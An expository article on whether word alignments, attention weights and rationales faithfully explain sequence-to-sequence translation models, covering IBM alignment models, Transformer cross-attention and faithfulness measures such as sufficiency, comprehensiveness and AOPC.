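# Alignments and rationales as explanations of sequence-to-sequence models

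## Alignment, attention and rationales in sequence models

A sequence-to-sequence model reads one sequence, the source, and writes another, the target, one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Translation is the standard example, and others include summarization and speech recognition, where the source is a recording. Users often want to know where a particular output word came from. One common answer is an alignment, which links the output word to positions in the source. Another is a rationale, which is a part of the input or a piece of reasoning text that someone offers as the basis of the output. Either can look convincing without describing the computation that chose the word, so we need to ask when each shows how the model produced its output.

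### Writing a sentence one token at a time

Most of these models have two parts. An encoder turns the source tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into vectors, and a decoder uses those vectors to write the target tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, gives the form that neural translation models share, in which the probability of a whole sentence is a product of next-token probabilities:

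$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

The target prefix $y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}$ consists of the tokens the decoder has already written. At step $i$ the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, appends it to the prefix, and repeats the process until it picks the end-of-sentence token.

Each factor depends on the source and on the prefix, and the prefix alone can rule out most words. Not many English words fit after "Look around", for example. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the split with a technique that divides a prediction's score among its inputs, layer by layer. Models with more training data relied more on the source. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) measures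 the same split more simply. It adds random noise to the vectors for the source tokens, leaves the prefix unchanged, and measures how much the probability of the next word varies, then does the reverse. An alignment has links to source positions only, so it omits the prefix's contribution.

### Alignment as a hidden variable

Word alignment is older than neural translation. *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) described five models, now known as the IBM models, that assign a probability to a French string given an English one. The system translated from French to English, so it used Bayes' rule to get the probability of the English given the French. In these models, an alignment links each French word to the English word it arose from. In the pair *Le programme a été mis en application* and *And the program has been implemented*,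 the word *implemented* connects to *mis*, *en* and *application*, while *And* connects to nothing.

Their training data, the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, paired sentences with sentences. Nobody had marked which word came from which. That makes the alignment a latent variable: a random variable that belongs to the model but whose value the data never show, so that any calculation has to sum over its possible values or sample from them. With $x$ for the English string, $y$ for the French one and $a$ for the alignment,

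$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y, a \mid x)$$

Model 1, the simplest of the five, treats all alignments as equally likely beforehand and lets each output word depend only on the source word it connects to:

$$p(y, a \mid x) = \frac{\epsilon}{(n+1)^m} \prod_{i=1}^{m} t(y_i \mid x_{a_i})$$

Here $t$ is a table of word-translation probabilities, $\epsilon$ is a constant for the length of the output, and $a_i = 0$ means the $i$-th output word came from no source word. A five-token source and a four-token output allow $6^4 = 1{,}296$ alignments. Brown and colleagues avoided listing them by swapping the sum and the product, which leaves a product of four sums of six terms each.

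They estimated $t$ with the EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm. Start with all entries equal. For every sentence pair, compute how often each pair of words should be expected to connect under the current table, then normalize those expected counts into a new table, and repeat until the numbers settle. The probability that output word $y_i$ connects to source position $j$, once both sentences are known, is

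$$\frac{t(y_i \mid x_j)}{\sum_{k=0}^{n} t(y_i \mid x_k)}$$

This fraction is the exact share of the word's probability that came through position $j$. The alignment is therefore always correct as an account of Model 1, though it can easily misrepresent how French and English words correspond, because Model 1 ignores word order. Brown and colleagues reported that the model often gave unsatisfactory alignments. Their later models add word positions and the number of output words that each source word tends to produce. From Model 3 onwards, the full sum over alignments is infeasible to compute, so they summed over a neighborhood of probable alignments instead.

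### Attention as the neural successor

Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, traces the line from these models to the attention mechanism. The first neural translation systems squeezed the whole source sentence into a single vector of fixed length, and their quality fell off on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector $h_j$ for each source position and had the decoder take a fresh weighted average of them at every step:

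$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The vector $s_{i-1}$ is the decoder's state, which summarizes the target prefix. The function $a$ (no longer an alignment here) is a small neural network that scores how well source position $j$ matches the next target word. Softmax exponentiates and normalizes these scores to give positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one. The average $c_i$ is the context vector, and the decoder predicts $y_i$ from it, the decoder's state and the previous word.

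Take the German sentence *Schaue um dich herum.*, in English "Look around you." The words *um* and *herum* together mean "around", and *dich* means "you". Suppose the decoder has written "Look" and is about to write its second word. With scores invented for the illustration, the step runs like this:

| Source token | Schaue | um | dich | herum | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $e_{2j}$ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
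| Weight $\alpha_{2j}$ | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

The context vector is $c_2 = 0.06h_1 + 0.43h_2 + 0.06h_3 + 0.43h_4 + 0.02h_5$, mostly an even blend of the vectors at *um* and *herum*. The decoder should give "around" a high probability given this vector and the prefix "Look". "Around" then joins the prefix, which changes the decoder state and therefore the scores. At the next step, most of the weight would ideally fall on *dich*.

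The weights look like alignment probabilities, and Bahdanau and colleagues read them that way, describing $c_i$ as an expected vector over possible alignments. But they also wrote that the alignment is "not considered to be a latent variable". Model 1 treats *um* and *herum* as alternative sources of "around" and adds up the probability from each. The decoder's averaging, called soft attention, combines the vectors first and then predicts once, which is in general a different calculation. The decoder also computes $\alpha_{ij}$ before it has chosen $y_i$, whereas the fraction from Model 1 uses the known output word. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes the first as a prior over alignments and the second as a posterior.

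The weights most useful for predicting a word also need not fall on its translation. For example, Bahdanau and colleagues' model translated *the man* as *l'homme*. Whether *the* becomes *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'* depends on the next word, so the weights for *l'* covered both *the* and *man*. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, make the same point about verbs, whose translation may depend on the subject and object.

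Koehn and Knowles gave the German sentence *Schaue um dich herum.* to attention-based systems trained on different texts. The system trained on film subtitles returned "Look around you.", the one trained on translations of the Koran returned "Take heed of your own souls.", and the one trained on software text returned "Switches to paused." In all three, softmax produces attention weights that sum to one, so anyone could draw an alignment from "souls" back to the German. The existence of that alignment would not be evidence that the German had much influence on the word.

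### Many heads, many layers, mixed vectors

The Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, drops the recurrent networks and uses attention throughout. Each decoder layer has a cross-attention step that plays the part of Bahdanau's attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the decoder, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the encoder's output, and $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector. The decoder processes the target prefix in a separate self-attention step, masked so that no position can attend to later ones.

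The first difficulty in getting an alignment from a Transformer is that there are too many candidates. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The original Transformer had six decoder layers with eight heads each, so every output token has 48 rows of cross-attention weights. The design doesn't specify which row to use as the alignment, and the choice matters. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compared the cross-attention weights of a speech recognizer with the same six-by-eight layout to saliency maps, which score each part of the recording by how much the prediction changes when that part is masked. The correlation for single heads ranged from about −0.02 to 0.52. Averaging the eight heads of the last layer gave 0.59, the highest in the comparison.

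Information about the prefix also bypasses cross-attention, because a residual connection adds the input of each step to its output. The cross-attention weights sum to one over the source whether the source determined the word or barely affected it.

A further problem is that the attention weight on position 3 applies to the encoder's vector at that position, which no longer represents the third word alone. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) defines context mixing as the property that, at each layer, information from the context can enter a token's representation. (Bahdanau's encoder also mixed context, since it ran one recurrent network forwards and another backwards over the whole sentence.) To measure the mixing, the paper zeroes one token's value vector inside a layer, keeps the attention pattern fixed, and records how much the other tokens' output vectors change. The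 test case was grammatical agreement, where one word determines the right answer. For example, the plural *pictures* calls for *do* rather than *does*. The new score identified the deciding word better than the other context-mixing scores, while raw self-attention weights did worse than random numbers.

It is less clear how much information mixes between tokens. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compares the size of other tokens' contribution to a token's representation with the size of the token's own contribution, within one attention block. The other tokens' share was well below half, but the measure leaves out the feed-forward part of the layer, and modest mixing accumulates over a stack of layers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports heavy mixing overall, though each token keeps some of its identity, with less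 remaining in later layers. Both papers studied encoders that fill in or classify text, not translation systems.

Papi and colleagues measured the effect of context mixing in a full encoder and decoder. They computed a second saliency map by blanking the encoder's output vectors instead of the audio, which removes the encoder's mixing from the comparison. Correlation with cross-attention rose by 0.03 to 0.18, and they estimated the influence of context mixing at 6.6–16.7%. The best correlations were still only 0.52 to 0.75, so mixing explains part of the mismatch and something in the decoder explains the rest.

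Many current systems have no cross-attention to inspect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes modern large language models as decoder-only models, which process the source and the target prefix as one sequence through a single self-attention stack. Encoder-decoder models remain in use for translation and summarization, and *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) tests two families of them, T5 and T5Gemma 2, alongside decoder-only models. But *T5Gemma 2* (2025) merges cross-attention with the decoder's self-attention and normalizes the weights jointly. The weights on the source and the prefix therefore sum to one together, and the source's total can fall well below one.

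### Rationales, and explanations built into a model

Rationales come from separate work on classifying and rating texts. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) define a rationale as a short subset of the input words that yields nearly the same prediction as the full text. Their main example is beer reviews. If the model gives a beer five stars for its look, the rationale should be a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

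Their system has two networks. A selector assigns each word a probability of being kept and samples a selection, and a predictor computes the rating from the kept words alone. The training data contain ratings but no marked phrases, so the selection is a latent variable, like the alignment in the IBM models. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) keeps the definition of a rationale and the two networks but changes the training method.

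In a sequence-to-sequence model, each output token can have its own rationale. Unlike an alignment, that rationale can include words from the target prefix. People also use "rationale" for the reasoning that a language model writes before or after its answer. This text is not a subset of the input, and whether the answer depended on it has to be tested separately.

These methods differ in where the explanation comes from. Averaging the cross-attention heads of a trained translation system, or computing a saliency map for it, extracts an explanation from a model that was not trained to produce one. Such an explanation is a hypothesis about the model's computation and must be tested for faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes what the model used. In the IBM models and the system of Lei and colleagues, the explanation is a variable inside the model, and the model has to use it to make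 a prediction. In Lei and colleagues' system, the predictor receives only the words that the selector keeps.

That guarantee is real but narrower than it may seem, because the selector processes the whole review before choosing words, and the words it keeps do not show why it kept them. An alignment variable placed on top of a modern encoder has a similar weakness, because the vector at the position it picks also contains information from other words. Building the variable into the model ensures that the output depends on it, but it may not mean what a reader takes it to mean, "this word came from that one". For explanations extracted afterwards, even the dependence is in doubt.

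## Deciding what an explanation must show and how to test it

The first step in testing an explanation is to write down what it claims. Someone who highlights *um* and *herum* in *Schaue um dich herum.* to explain the word "around" could mean that these two words were enough for the model to write it, or that the model needed them and would have written something else without them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a rationale can be read either way, and that nobody can call it accurate until they have picked one reading. Scores for individual tokens allow more readings, for example that each score predicts how far the output's probability would fall without that token.

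The claim should also say which part of the input it covers, because the prefix influences the output too. Even if *dich* mattered more than any other source word, the model may have written "you" because of the prefix. A claim about the source alone is fine as long as nobody reads it as a claim about the whole input.

Some explanations concern a component instead of the input, such as "this cross-attention head carried the information from *dich*". Deleting *dich* can't test that claim, because the deletion changes what every head receives, so the test has to change the component itself. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) does this with activation patching, which replaces an internal state of the model and measures the effect on its output. A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one, and it is poor evidence that no feature carries an effect. *Evaluating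 the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which studies features inside a language model, suggests that a deletion can spread its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

For written reasoning, *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which means that the text reflects how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, which means that the prediction also depended on the text. Text that the model writes after its answer can be faithful only in the explanatory sense, because the answer already existed.

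### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

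They conclude that tests of faithfulness should leave out human judgement. People can't tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Human-marked answers don't help either, because they show what the model should have done. If a model mistranslates a word, a faithful explanation has to point to whatever caused the error, which no annotator would have marked as the right source.

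How well people work with an explanation is also a poor guide to whether it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model made its predictions.

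DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measured both properties in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked rationales. On movie reviews, they ranked the words of each review by attention weight and by LIME, a method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. The attention ranking agreed better with the human rationales (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect), but removing its top words weakened the prediction less (by 0.13 on average, against 0.19 for LIME). But on two of the other datasets, LIME did better on both properties.

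Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two diverge.

### Alignment error rate

The usual score for word alignments is the alignment error rate (AER), and it measures plausibility. Annotators mark a set $S$ of sure links and a larger set $P$ of possible links, which contains the sure ones. If $A$ is the set of predicted links, then

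$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

In the earlier example, *Schaue um dich herum.* and "Look around you.", annotators might mark four sure links: *Schaue* with "Look", *herum* with "around", *dich* with "you", and the two full stops. They might also mark *um* with "around" as a possible link. Suppose a method predicts five links: the sure links for "Look", "around" and "you", the possible link between "around" and *um*, and a wrong link between the English full stop and *dich*. Sure links also count as possible, so the method has three sure matches and four possible matches, and AER is $1 - (3+4)/(5+4) = 0.22$.

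AER is the right score when the links themselves will be used, for example when software copies bold type from a source word to its translation. But it can reward wrong explanations of how a model chose a word and penalize correct ones. If the model predicted "you" from the prefix, AER still counts a link to *dich* as correct, even though *dich* didn't lead to the prediction. And AER would probably penalize the weight that Bahdanau and colleagues' system put on *man* when writing *l'*, though the system needed that word.

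### Removing tokens

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test the two readings of a rationale directly. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its original prediction on the full input, $m(r)$ the probability it gives the same prediction when it sees only the rationale $r$, and $m(x \setminus r)$ the probability when it sees everything else. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

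If the full input gives a probability of 0.80, the rationale alone 0.72 and the rest alone 0.20, then sufficiency is 0.08 and comprehensiveness is 0.60. The names are a little confusing, because sufficiency is the probability lost by keeping only the rationale, so a low score is good. A high comprehensiveness score is good, since it is the probability lost by removing the rationale.

DeYoung and colleagues wrote these formulas for classifiers. For a sequence-to-sequence model, $m$ can be the probability of one output token given the source and the target prefix, and the tester has to decide how to treat the prefix. Suppose deleting *dich* but keeping the prefix "Look around" lowers the probability of "you" only from 0.80 to 0.75. Then the model hardly needed *dich*, given that prefix. To test a claim about everything the model used, the tester has to remove prefix tokens too.

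The two scores can support opposite conclusions about the same rationale. Suppose a model writes "around" with probability 1 if the input contains either *um* or *herum*, and with probability 0 otherwise. When the input contains both, the rationale *um* has a sufficiency gap of 0, so it is enough. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, because *herum* remains after *um* is removed. Low comprehensiveness may therefore mean only that the input contains redundant evidence. If the model instead requires both words, the rationale *um* has a sufficiency gap of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 1, so it is necessary but not sufficient.

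Both scores need a baseline. In one of the ERASER datasets, removing the words with the highest attention weights lowered the predicted probability by 0.11 on average, but removing random words lowered it by 0.08. It is also easier for a longer rationale to score well on both tests, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) removes the same number of tokens for every method it compares. It counts only whether the prediction changes, which is easy to interpret but coarse, because a word whose probability falls from 0.80 to 0.45 counts as unaffected if it remains the most likely.

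### Deletion curves

Many methods give every token a score and never commit to a rationale of a fixed length. A deletion curve avoids having to choose one. The tester removes tokens one after another, starting with the highest score, and records the drop in the output each time. The average drop is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write it as

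$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ f(x) - f(x \setminus r_{1:i}) \right]$$

where $r_{1:i}$ are the first $i$ of the $N$ tokens in the ranking. Removing the highest-scoring tokens first gives a version of comprehensiveness, and removing the lowest-scoring ones first gives a version of sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues use fewer steps, at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

Edin and colleagues found a serious problem with comparing these averages between models. For example, two models might each simply add up contributions from four tokens, which are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both models give 1.0 on the full input, and for each the list of contributions is exactly the correct explanation. Removing tokens in order of contribution, largest first, produces total drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in the first model, an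 average of 0.75. In the second model the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second gets a higher score because its model relies on fewer tokens.

The same thing happens in real classifiers. On one set of short reviews, the best AOPC that any ranking could reach was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading conferences that had compared AOPC scores across models. They fix the problem by finding the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of deletion can produce for a given model and input, and rescaling the score to that range. Long inputs have too many possible orders to try them all, so they use an approximate search to find the extremes.

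Rescaling changed which models appeared to have more faithful explanations, but mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within a model. The rank correlation between the rankings before and after rescaling was 0.81 to 0.99 for methods and as low as 0.25 for models. A deletion curve is thus a reasonable way to choose between two saliency methods for one translation system, but without rescaling it is unsuitable for deciding which of two systems is easier to explain.

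### Inputs the model has never seen

All removal tests share a flaw. Deleting *um* and *herum* leaves *Schaue dich.*, which is odd German and unlike most of the model's training data. If the probability of "around" then falls, the cause may be the missing words, or it may be that the model behaves erratically on strange input.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put the objection more carefully. They write that for one particular trained model, replacing the tokens undoubtedly caused the drop, but we don't know whether the drop reflects anything the model learned. Suppose a model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the tester replaces the word with a special mask token and compares the two outputs. But the training data never contained the mask token,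 so the model's output for it depends on factors such as the random initial weights. A different random seed could therefore give a different explanation, even though the seed is irrelevant to why a word counts as positive.

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) replaces masked tokens with padding tokens, because models learn in training that padding carries no information. The method searches for the mask that does best on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness together. Such a search can easily reach inputs on which a network behaves unpredictably, so the method adds penalties and noise to restrain it.

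The scores are also easy to inflate because shortened inputs look unusual. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) wraps a classifier in a small program that detects when a test has removed the rationale and then reports low confidence in the original prediction. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention-based rationales and from 0.05 to 0.65 for randomly chosen ones. The classifier's accuracy did not change, and the explanations were no better. Few people would do this deliberately, but a model trained to score well on comprehensiveness might learn something similar.

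A partial control is to delete the same number of random tokens, which also produces odd inputs, and compare the effects. One remedy is to fine-tune the model on partial contexts, so that its training covers shortened inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to require both that scores predict the effect of changing the input and that the model's training covered that kind of change. Deletion tests on an ordinary translation model fail the second condition. They still give some evidence, but a small drop in probability deserves little weight.

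### Does sufficiency measure how informative a rationale is?

A low sufficiency gap seems to mean that the rationale contains the useful part of the input. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this on human-marked rationales. If these rationales are informative, training a model to attend to them should help, and most where the gap is low.

They used six datasets, some in several versions, giving 14 tasks, and four small language models. For each they computed the gap in the probability of the correct label. They then retrained the models with a penalty that pushed attention towards the rationale words. The penalty improved average results on only six to eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. BERT gained most on detecting arguments about topics it had not been trained on. Its score rose by 14% on those topics, compared with 1% on familiar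 ones.

The gap did not predict these gains. Across datasets, the strongest correlation in the expected direction was −0.49, for BERT, which is not statistically significant with so few datasets. Within datasets, the relationship was often the reverse of what was expected. BERT and GPT-Neo made far more correct predictions on the tenth of examples with the *largest* gaps than on the tenth with the smallest. For Pythia and ModernBERT, the difference was slight or inconsistent. The gap was also unrelated to how well a model could learn to pick out the rationale words.

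The reversed pattern seems partly arithmetic, since the gap can be large and positive only if the model gives the correct label a high probability on the full input, and large and negative only if it gives the label a low one. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the score as a measure of how much useful information a rationale holds. Kamp and colleagues propose calling it contextual impact, since it measures what the rest of the input adds to the rationale or takes away from it. In one of their examples, the phrase "the greatest family-oriented" gets a higher probability of positive sentiment by itself than within its full sentence, because the other words lower it. The study concerns human rationales in classification, so it doesn't refute sufficiency as a test of whether a model can repeat its prediction from fewer tokens.

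### Cases with a known answer

Another approach is to use a task for which the tester knows what a faithful explanation would be. Suppose we train a model to reverse strings of random letters. If it does so reliably, its first output letter must depend on the last input letter, because nothing else in the input determines it. An alignment that points elsewhere is wrong about where the information came from. The model may still have moved that information between positions inside the encoder, so we can't tell from this test which internal vector the decoder used. An explanation method that works on this task may also fail on a real one, such as translating German.

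*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses data in which no word or position predicts the label. If an explanation method keeps highlighting the same positions on such data, the bias comes from the method, and a sound measure of faithfulness should give that method a lower score.

To test a written explanation, a tester can plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses this test as one of its measures. The tester also has to check that the hint changed the answer, because a faithful explanation doesn't need to mention a hint that had no effect.

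In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) applied the idea to the measures themselves. They made two versions of a language model with different false beliefs, such as that Rihanna is a researcher in one and a lawyer in the other. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only to the first version. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which random scoring would do half the time.

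Across two models and four tasks, none of the seven measures tested was reliably better than chance (0.50). The best measure, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, scored significantly above 0.50 in five of eight comparisons. Another, which replaces the reasoning with dots, was right on fact-checking 82% of the time for one model and 28% of the time for the other. Measures that return only yes or no scored near zero, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because they often give both explanations the same result and the scoring rule counts a tie as a failure. Letting such measures use the size of the change in probability raised the score of one of them from 0.03 to 0.75.

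The known answers were also uncertain, because they depend on the edits having worked. On the analogy task, the edited model assigned the higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation in fewer than half of the pairs, so the results for that task are weak evidence about the measures.

### Simulation

Simulation tests whether an explanation helps somebody else predict the model's output. The somebody can be a person or a second model, called the simulator. Zaman and Srivastava give the usual formula, in which $y$ is the first model's output, $x$ the input and $\varepsilon$ the explanation:

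$$\text{gain} = \text{acc}(y \mid x, \varepsilon) - \text{acc}(y \mid x)$$

If the simulator predicts the output correctly 60% of the time from the input alone and 75% of the time with the explanation added, the gain is 0.15. The simulator must predict what the first model wrote, including any mistakes, rather than the correct translation.

The main difficulty is that an explanation can reveal the answer. A note that reads "because *um ... herum* means around" reveals the next word to the simulator, whether or not it describes how the first model chose that word. This problem is severe for alignments. A simulator that knows German and sees a link to *dich* will guess "you", so any alignment that a translator would approve of will improve the simulator's predictions, even if the first model relied on the prefix. A fairer test would have the simulator predict something the explanation can't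 reveal, such as what the first model will write after someone changes a source word.

An explanation can also predict a model's behavior without describing how the model works, because two systems can agree on every test sentence and compute their answers differently. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, note that judging an explanation by how well it reproduces a model's behavior assumes that similar behavior comes from similar reasoning.

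### When the measures disagree

So it isn't surprising that measures of faithfulness rank explanations differently. One test counts how many tokens must be removed before the prediction flips, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that the explanations that do best on it may do worst on sufficiency. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also reports weak correlations between popular measures, and describes methods that rank first on one measure and last on another.

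Shanklin and colleagues show that this can happen even without noise or a badly trained model. They construct a model that takes four input tokens and gives the full input a score of 1.00. Deleting each token on its own lowers the score by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Each of three explanations assigns scores to the tokens, and its rationale is the two highest-scoring tokens. The last column gives the mean squared error between each explanation's scores and the four single-token drops.

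| Rationale | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Error in predicted drops (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.70 | **0** |
| Tokens 2 and 3 | **0.65** | 0.75 | 0.064 |
| Tokens 3 and 4 | 0.70 | **0.95** | 0.070 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the drop from removing any single token, but its top two tokens are nearly useless by themselves because the model combines tokens instead of adding up their separate effects. All three columns are correct, and they address different questions about the same model.

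*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting several measures along with their disagreements. This is a sensible safeguard, but a table of conflicting scores doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust an explanation. Shanklin and colleagues want testers to choose the measure based on how people will use the explanation, which seems right. For example, an editor may want to know whether a person's name in a translation came from the source or the model made it up. The editor is asking whether the name in the source was necessary for the model to write it. To find out, testers can delete or change the name in the source, keep the prefix fixed, and check whether the model still writes the original name. A good sufficiency score or a low AER would not answer this question.

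## Reading a word alignment from attention weights

An encoder-decoder Transformer computes cross-attention weights every time it translates, so reading an alignment from them takes almost no extra computation. Each head in each decoder layer produces a matrix with one row per decoding step and one column per source token. The basic method is to choose a layer, average its heads' matrices, and link each target token to the source token with the highest weight in its row. The settings that give the best word alignment often differ from those that best explain the model's output.

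### Matching rows to words

We first have to choose which row of attention weights belongs to each output word. Suppose the decoder generates "Look around you" one word at a time. To align "around", we can use the weights from the second step, when "Look" is the newest input and "around" is the output, or from the third step, when "around" is the newest input and "you" is the output.

An explanation of why the model chose "around" needs the output-side weights, because the model used those to make the choice. But the decoder computes them before it chooses the word. As Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, two translations that share a prefix and then continue with different words therefore have identical weights at that step, even when those words translate different source words. Input-side weights avoid this problem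 because the decoder's state includes the word by then. Chen and colleagues trained small networks to recover tokens from the decoder states of a German-English model. The best network recovered more than 98% of the input tokens at every layer, but at most 83.5% of the output tokens.

The right layer depends on whether we align the decoder's input or its output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, give the example of a decoder whose newest input is "a" and whose next output is "student". The early layers put most weight on *ein* ("a") and the later layers on *Schüler* ("student"). In Chen and colleagues' six-layer model, input-side alignments had an AER of 20.9% at layer 3 and 81.5% at layer 6. On the output side, the fifth of six layers usually does best. Averaging over all layers works poorly, and raised the input-side AER from 20.9% to 54.7%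 and the output-side AER from 33.3% to 40.9%.

Copying a layer number from a paper is also unwise. The best input-side layer was layer 2 for Kobayashi and colleagues and layer 3 for Chen and colleagues, although both teams trained six-layer German-English models. To choose a layer without human-marked links, Chen and colleagues train a second model in the opposite direction, extract an alignment from every layer of both models, and pick the pair of layers whose alignments agree most. For German and English, this method picked layer 3 in both models, which was also the best layer when they checked against human links.

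Human annotators link whole words, but the models work on pieces of words. Koehn and Knowles add up the weights over the pieces of a source word and average them over the pieces of a target word. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, link two words if any of their pieces link. Taking only the highest weight also links every target token to exactly one source token. "Around" then can't link to both *um* and *herum*, and a word with no counterpart in the source still gets a link. A common fix is to align with two models, one for each direction, and merge the results, although the merged alignment no longer describes what either model did. Merging brought Chen and colleagues' AER down to 17.9%, from 20.9% and 25.7% for the separate directions.

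Finally, we have to choose which translation to feed through the decoder. Studies that report AER use the human reference translation, because that is the text the annotators aligned. At some steps the model would have written a different word, and the attention weights then correspond to that word rather than the one in the reference. To explain an actual output, we should use the model's own translation.

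### Early signs that attention can diverge from alignment

In 2017, Koehn and Knowles compared the attention weights of recurrent translation systems with the links from fast-align, a statistical aligner based on IBM Model 2. For each output word, they checked whether the source word that fast-align picked also had the highest attention weight. It did for 72.5% to 78.0% of words in five of the six language directions they tried, but for only 14.9% from German to English, where all the links in their example seemed to be off by one position.

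Fast-align also makes mistakes, so these figures are not error rates. But random mistakes by the aligner would not shift every link by one word. Koehn and Knowles had no intuitive explanation for the shift. They considered German-English an outlier, though they had seen equally large divergence with other training data. The weights may have followed the decoder's input word instead of its output word, as they do in the early layers of a Transformer, but Koehn and Knowles did not test this. The German-English system still translated well, so good translations are not evidence that the highest weights fall on the right words.

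### Attention to the end of the sentence

Transformers have a more systematic problem, which Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*. They trained a German-English Transformer with six layers and four heads per layer on 1.9 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, and tested it on 508 hand-aligned pairs. Many target words had their highest weight on the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark of the German sentence. These included ordinary words, words without a direct translation, and the last pieces of words that the tokenizer had split. These cases made up 60.6% of alignment errors on the output side and 38.7% on the input side.

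These links are wrong as alignments, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that they give real information about the model, because a large weight on the end-of-sentence token adds almost nothing to a head's output. Each head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, and that token's value vector had a length close to zero in every head.

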